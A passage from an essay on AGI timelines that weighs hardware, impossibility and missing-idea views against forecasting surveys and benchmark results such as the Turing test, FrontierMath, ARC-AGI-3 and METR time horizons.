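The card can do 8.3 × 10¹³. He considers 10¹⁴ very conservative, because a program could carry out the brain's method directly without imitating its neurons, which might reduce the computation needed by another factor of a hundred. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, computers running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play its games, but a near-perfect imitation later needed about 3,000 megahertz.

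To estimate the cortex's memory, he guessed that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and still hold 100 times as much as any person knows about the subjects it covers. A person's knowledge of those subjects would then take about 1 gigabyte. He thought such knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. The card could read all of that 100 times a second.

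In June 2024, Byrnes raised the memory limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He left his probabilities unchanged because he had already allowed for errors of this size. The card has only 24 gigabytes, so a system that stored 100 would have to keep most of it in slower parts of the computer.

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell objected that a compressed memory takes more computation to use. An efficient network might need to be as large as the brain's, with 10¹⁴ connections, and the computer would have to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes a second. The card can fetch 10¹² bytes a second, so the system would need about 100 cards, which would cost $160,000 at about $1,600 each. Most households could not afford that, but a laboratory easily could, so the objection does not refute the view that AI lacks an idea.

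The median forecast on Metaculus was much further from Byrnes's estimate, at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 3,000 times his figure. He suspects the forecasters assumed that methods would not improve much before AGI.

The case is weaker for training. A brain that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 20 years performs about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. By this comparison, the hardware to train an AGI has existed for years. But the calculation leaves out what evolution contributed before birth, which Byrnes thinks a small team could replace by trial and error. By his figures, raising an engineer to age 20 takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. He cites an estimate by the AI analyst Holden Karnofsky that the corresponding ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap, and closing it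 would be most of the problem by Chollet's definition.

### Hardware overhang

If the idea is discovered after suitable hardware has become plentiful, people can use it immediately on all the chips that already exist. The surplus of hardware over what the new method needs is called a *hardware overhang*, and it grows every year that the idea remains undiscovered. General intelligence could then arrive suddenly after decades of seemingly little progress.

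The hardware view suggests a more gradual path. Suppose the first AGI needs all 100,000 chips in the largest data centre. If better methods cut the compute each copy needs to a third each year and the data centre's compute grows fourfold, the number of copies it can run grows 12-fold a year, from one at the start to 1,728 after three years and 100,000 after about 4.6. If the first AGI instead runs on a single chip, the same data centre can run 100,000 copies as soon as training ends.

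In practice the jump would be smaller, because the first version of a new method usually wastes a lot of compute. Byrnes considers the objection that the first AGI will barely run on the world's largest cluster. He replies that people do far more experiments on small machines than on large ones, so a start-up or a university group might find the method and refine it there. His reply assumes that a small group can test the method cheaply. If general intelligence depends on many small improvements, each will use up some of the surplus as it arrives, and progress will look gradual.

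A recent result shows a hardware overhang on a very small scale. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small network, designed for Chollet's original puzzles, that roughly matched much larger reasoning models. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one H100 chip. A leading AI chip of 2017 had about an eighth of the H100's peak speed, so it might have needed a day and a half. Chollet published the puzzles in 2019, so sufficient hardware was on sale before the test existed. But the researchers knew what kind of puzzle to design for, and the network solves only those puzzles. The result shows that a good design can replace a lot of compute on one narrow task.

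Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited compute overhang in 2023 as a reason to build AGI sooner, writing that this would leave less overhang and probably lead to a slower takeoff. Byrnes gives this argument little weight because he estimates that the overhang is already here.

### Whether scale supplies the missing abilities

People who doubt the missing-idea view point out that AI has since gained abilities it was once said to lack. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. LeCun can still argue that describing an event is different from predicting it in video, but his original claim was about what a model could learn from text.

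Chollet revised his expectations after OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on his original test in December 2024, writing that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated", as quoted by Willison. He later described the test as minimal. According to another post by Willison, Chollet thinks passing it shows that a system has some ability to adapt, but shows little about how close that ability is to a person's.

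Proponents of this view can reply that o3 required a new idea, not just scale. OpenAI trained its reasoning models with a new method that rewarded them for correct answers to problems, which encouraged useful chains of reasoning. ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning systems a technology "on par with the invention of LLMs" and added that AGI still needed new ideas.

I think this counter-reply is right about o3, but it makes the missing-idea view a poor reason to expect slow progress, because a missing idea can be found soon when thousands of well-equipped people are looking for it. If reward training was such an idea, the field found it and put it to use within only a few years of GPT-3. Compute helped too, because researchers need it to test ideas and because reward training works much better on a model that is already capable.

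### What would make the view testable

Supporters of this view can call any success a new idea, and opponents can credit any new idea to the hardware that made it practical. To avoid this, both sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as scaling. For example, they could count a larger model, more data and longer training as scaling, and a new training goal or network design as an idea.

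They could then increase compute while keeping the method fixed and measure the error on the supposedly missing ability. The table gives two invented cases.

| Compute | Error if scaling is enough | Error if an idea is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20% | 20% |
| 10× | 10% | 15% |
| 100× | 5% | 12.5% |
| 1,000× | 2.5% | 11.3% |

In the last column, the error approaches 10% but never falls below it, no matter how much compute developers add. Researchers need several large increases in compute to tell the two cases apart, because noisy measurements could hide the difference at first. They also need new test problems, since a model may have seen the old ones in training.

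Chollet has gone some way towards a fair test. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that the best models scored below 1% when his third test came out in 2026, and that he said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such an improvement within months. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, praised "how efficiently it learns" to solve new environments, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

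ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and tracked them in a shorthand of its own. These are symbolic world models of a kind, so they bear on what Marcus and LeCun say is missing, although the games are far simpler than the physical world. The result is strong evidence that current systems can build such models. Outsiders can't tell whether the ability came from scale or from a new idea unless they learn how Astra's training differed from that of earlier models.

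LeCun's claim can be tested more directly by giving a JEPA system and a language-model system the same video, robot recordings and compute, then having each control a robot in a kitchen neither has seen. If LeCun is right, the JEPA system should do clearly better, and its lead should not shrink as both systems get more compute.

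## What each view predicts and how the predictions have fared

The hardware, impossibility and missing-idea views give different answers to four questions about the future of AI.

| Question | Hardware view | Impossibility view | Missing-idea view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when compute grows faster or slower? | AGI arrives earlier or later | Existing abilities improve faster or slower, but AGI never arrives | Existing abilities improve faster or slower, and the date of AGI changes only if researchers can test ideas faster |
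| Is there a lasting ceiling on performance? | No, as long as compute keeps growing | Yes, on at least some of the mental work that people do | Yes, until somebody finds the idea |
| Is arrival gradual, sudden or never? | Gradual | Never | Possibly sudden |
| What would a large fall in hardware prices change? | AGI would come sooner | Limited kinds of AI would become cheaper | Limited kinds of AI and experiments would become cheaper, and the hardware overhang would grow |

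A machine's failure at a task seldom helps us choose between the impossibility view and the missing-idea view, because both predict a limit on what machines can do. They differ only about whether anyone will ever raise that limit. If compute has stopped growing, a plateau is also consistent with the hardware view.

Successes are more informative than failures, at least when somebody named the task in advance and said that no machine could do it. Even then, a success refutes only the claim about that task. Searle's argument sets no limit on performance, so test results can neither support nor refute it.

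### Late and never in one forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, and people who work in industry and policy. In April and May 2026, it asked them for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked them to assume that this would happen and give the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert answered 80% and 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047.

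The experts' median estimates of the chance of AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, were 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20% and 60%.

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057, not in 2050. This date is approximate because the calculation multiplies medians from two separate questions, and the result may not match any single panellist's forecast.

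The remaining 20% includes the impossibility view, AGI that arrives after 2100, AGI that most of the panel refuses to recognise, and AGI that is too expensive to meet the survey's definition. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A system that did all this work at ten times the human cost would not count until its cost halved, so the forecast depends partly on the price of hardware.

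"Late" and "never" also respond differently to the passage of time. Suppose that a forecaster accepts the numbers in the table and 2050 passes without AGI. The chance that it will not come before 2100 rises to

0.20 / (1 − 0.40) = 33%.

If 2065 also passes without AGI, the probability rises to 0.20 / (1 − 0.60) = 50%. Someone who was certain from the start that AGI would come before 2100 would only predict a later date.

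### Why panellists expected slow progress

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the reasons that the same panel's 339 experts and other participants gave in 2025 for expecting slow or fast progress by 2030. These reasons do not directly explain the later median of 2050, since an obstacle that lasts until 2030 may be gone long before 2050.

Some participants who expected slow progress thought that language models would need a "massive paradigm shift", which is the missing-idea view. Others pointed to the cost of compute and especially to energy, which one of them expected to be "the chief bottleneck to AI progress". They also mentioned a shortage of good training data and doubted that AI would become reliable enough, but neither concern clearly belongs to any of the three views. A roboticist thought that sensors and communication delays would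 limit robots however intelligent they were. This is a serious reason to expect few household robots, but it matters less if AGI is defined only by non-physical work.

Murphy and colleagues describe these reasons but don't count how many people gave each one. None of the explanations they quote on overall progress claims that general intelligence is impossible for any machine. One participant wrote that strong AGI would not exist by 2030, but that is only a claim about timing.

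The panel's best-known figures on slow progress come from Murphy and colleagues, who wrote that the average expert saw a 28% chance of "slow" progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress. But *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

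People with similar information often disagree about timelines. Sarma and colleagues found that much of the disagreement remains even when everyone uses the same definition of AGI. Forecasters' recent accuracy has not settled the disagreement either. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the events of 2025 slightly better than people who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance.

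The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose only slightly between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity.

### A five-minute conversation

In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith made the unusually testable prediction that no machine could master human dialogue "in its full generality". They considered the hurdles to training a machine to converse convincingly "insurmountable", though they allowed that machines might converse in highly restricted contexts. They wrote that no system had come close, from ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot of the 1960s, to Siri and Alexa.

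Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tried the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Both the person and the machine tried to be chosen. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

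Some of the language models received only short instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose it half the time.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
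|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not simply guessing. Those who talked to GPT-4.5 noticed a difference between it and a person but drew the wrong conclusion from it. If they had all reversed their final choices, they would have identified the human 73% of the time.

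Another experiment seems to contradict this result. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely and set no five-minute limit. Only one participant mistook the language model for a person, and participants needed more than five minutes to decide. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports nine correct identifications in ten games.

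But Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5. Suppose it would win 21% of games, as the related GPT-4o did in the five-minute version. The chance that it wins at most one game in ten is then

0.79¹⁰ + 10 × 0.21 × 0.79⁹ = 0.35.

The two experiments are therefore compatible, and the ten games cannot show how GPT-4.5 would do in a longer test.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* also objects that interrogators got worse at spotting the machine as they played more games, when practice should have made them better. The number of games had a significant effect among the Prolific participants but not among the undergraduates, whom GPT-4.5 also fooled most of the time. The paper's own version of the test adds a quiz beforehand and a bonus for correct answers. The bonus is a sensible improvement, because many interrogators made little effort to catch the machine.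 Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to override the machine's instructions.

The result counts against the claim that no machine could learn to converse convincingly, since the interrogators were free to raise any subject. It doesn't refute the general claim about dialogue, because a teenager who gives four-word answers and admits to knowing little avoids most of what makes conversation difficult. Landgrebe and Smith had also written in 2019, before this result, that passing Turing's test was not a useful criterion for AGI. Their standard was a machine that can talk about an open-ended variety of topics without any special effort from people.

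The test is weak evidence for or against the hardware and missing-idea views, because GPT-4.5 gained 37 percentage points from the persona, a page of instructions that required no extra training.

### Mathematics that should have lasted until 2030

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from very hard undergraduate level to specialist level and typically take an expert hours or days. Tier 4 problems can take weeks or months.

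In 2025, when the best score on the first three tiers was 19%, the median expert on the panel predicted it would reach 31% by the end of that year, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The median member of the public expected only 50% by 2030. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math", arguing that advanced mathematics needs creativity that linguistic patterns do not supply. Others thought there was too little human-written mathematics for models to learn from.

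The record on these tiers had reached 29% by August 2025 and was still 29% in November. The best score on the harder Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026. It then solved the tier's last problem that no AI system had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Such a system would very probably score well over 75% on the easier tiers, more than four years before the median expert expected it.

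The two Tier 4 scores are not strictly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of those errors may have lowered earlier scores by causing correct answers to be marked wrong. The panel's forecasts refer to the original problems, so the official result in 2030 could be lower than current ability would suggest. But such errors can't explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

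The panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians have so far solved one of these seven famous problems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI released the papers in October 2026, a month after claiming a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven problems. OpenAI warned that results without machine-checked proofs could contain errors, so it is too early to count this as a success.

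The FrontierMath result is strong evidence against the mathematician's doubt, and against any version of the missing-idea view on which current methods cannot do advanced mathematics. It has little bearing on Landgrebe and Smith's main argument. They distinguish systems that explicit equations can describe from complex systems such as people and societies, and a mathematics problem with one checkable answer is much closer to the first kind. People who hold the hardware view would expect this result, but methods improved over the same fourteen months, so it doesn't show that hardware was responsible.

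### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the third of Chollet's tests, consists of games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and its report on GPT-6 Astra give these scores.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
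| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the model the state of the game and carries out the moves the model chooses. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models and treats 62.7% as the fair score for comparison. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model during a long game.

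Sceptics can reasonably object to headlines based on the 99.9%, since part of that score is due to the surrounding software. But the 37-point gap is still relevant to why progress has been slow, because the model was the same in both cases, so the improvement did not come from a larger training run. If better handling of a model's working memory is enough to close most of the remaining gap on this test, then only a modest engineering improvement was missing, and it needed no new theory of intelligence.

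The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months counts against a lasting limit on how well AI systems can learn new games. It weakens Chollet's version of the missing-idea view more than LeCun's, because games on a screen don't test whether a system can predict the physical world. The idea may still have been missing in March, and somebody may have found it by September.

### Longer tasks and a higher index

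A slowdown in AI progress should appear in broad measures of ability. The table combines METR's time horizon for software tasks, at a 50% success rate, with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
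| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. METR later corrected an assumption, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or only about a month of progress at the 89-day doubling rate.

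Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the index's rise since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before. The index rose by 17 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year, so progress had not slowed by September 2026.

This counts against claims that AI had already stalled, and against Dettmers's early forecast that models would stop improving much by about 2023. It cannot refute forecasts of a later slowdown, such as the one by Whitfill and his colleagues, who expect compute to grow more slowly after 2028. Researchers cannot test the hardware view properly until compute growth slows, which has not happened yet. Landgrebe and Smith can also accept every number in the table, because they never said how long a software task a machine could complete.

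The panel's forecasts for METR's measure assume a sharp slowdown. They concern the time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the 2026 survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave an even chance that a model would reach 8 hours by 2030. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings:

log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 1.18.

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implied one doubling every seven months over the roughly eight months that remained in the year. Their forecast of 8 hours by the middle of 2030 implied another 1.23 doublings over the next three and a half years, or one every 34 months. In effect, they extended the old trend to December and then expected progress to become about five times slower.

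On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the experts' forecast for December. If the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, a model will reach 8 hours in early 2027. The median forecast for reaching 8 hours was 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

Even the panel's "slow" scenario for 2030 is partly out of date. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. METR's 50% time horizon passed eight hours in early 2026. Freelance jobs are often less clearly specified than METR's tasks, so the two are not equivalent, but the programming part of the scenario no longer requires four more years of progress.

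METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find a 50% time horizon, a test needs enough long tasks for the model to fail about half of them. If a model passes most of the longest tasks available, its results could look the same whether its true time horizon is 20 hours or 100. The entry for Mythos is therefore a lower bound. Until METR has longer tasks, this measure cannot show whether progress has sped up or slowed down beyond 16 hours.

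### Flawed and contaminated tests

In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith replied to the evidence from benchmarks, arguing that high scores often come from badly built tests or from training data that included the answers.

Their main example is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from public software projects. A model tries to fix each problem, and the fix counts if it passes the project's own tests. Leading models scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on this smaller set. The company had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

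Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, while flawed tests that reject correct repairs make it look worse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the 138 problems made up 27.6% of the set, which therefore has 500 problems. About 82 of the 500, or 16%, are flawed. If all of these reject correct repairs, the highest score a model could get without memorising answers is about 84%. A model that scores 80% may then be close to that limit, and one that scores 95% would probably have memorised answers.

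Landgrebe and Smith also compare SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which uses private commercial software that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They concede that the new problems were deliberately longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. Measuring that part would require a set of private problems as difficult as the public ones.

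Multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge have similar problems. In one experiment that Landgrebe and Smith cite, some commercial models could guess a wrong answer option that the researchers had hidden, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. A review of 55 studies, which they also cite, found no consistently reliable way to detect such contamination.

Companies can raise a score by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and chance moves each rating by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points above the true value. Landgrebe and Smith explain such cases by Goodhart's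 law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

These criticisms are strong against small differences between models on old public tests, which Sarma and colleagues say often become too easy within two years. They are much weaker against FrontierMath, whose problems are unpublished, and against the Turing test, where every conversation was new. ARC-AGI-3 is in between, because its official scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, but a developer can still train a model on many similar games. Landgrebe and Smith discuss neither FrontierMath nor ARC-AGI-3.

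They also acknowledge that an audit can show a test is faulty without showing that models lack the ability it tests. They accept that models continue to make measurable, though smaller, gains on tests that resist contamination, and they say the failures of benchmarks do not prove that AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith make a new prediction about tests that use constantly renewed, non-ergodic data held back from training. If such a test resists optimisation, they expect models to fail on sequences absent from their training material. Astra's score of 62.7% on unfamiliar games is some evidence against this. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that each game has fixed rules, while human life has no such stable patterns.

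Landgrebe and Smith's prediction would be more useful if they named a task and a score in advance. A suitable task might be running a small company's customer service for a year while its products, prices and regulations keep changing. If models still did much worse than people after several large increases in compute, that would count against the hardware view, but it would not show whether the models needed a new idea or the task was impossible for machines. If a model did as well as experienced staff, Landgrebe and Smith could no longer say that machines cannot cope with a changing environment.
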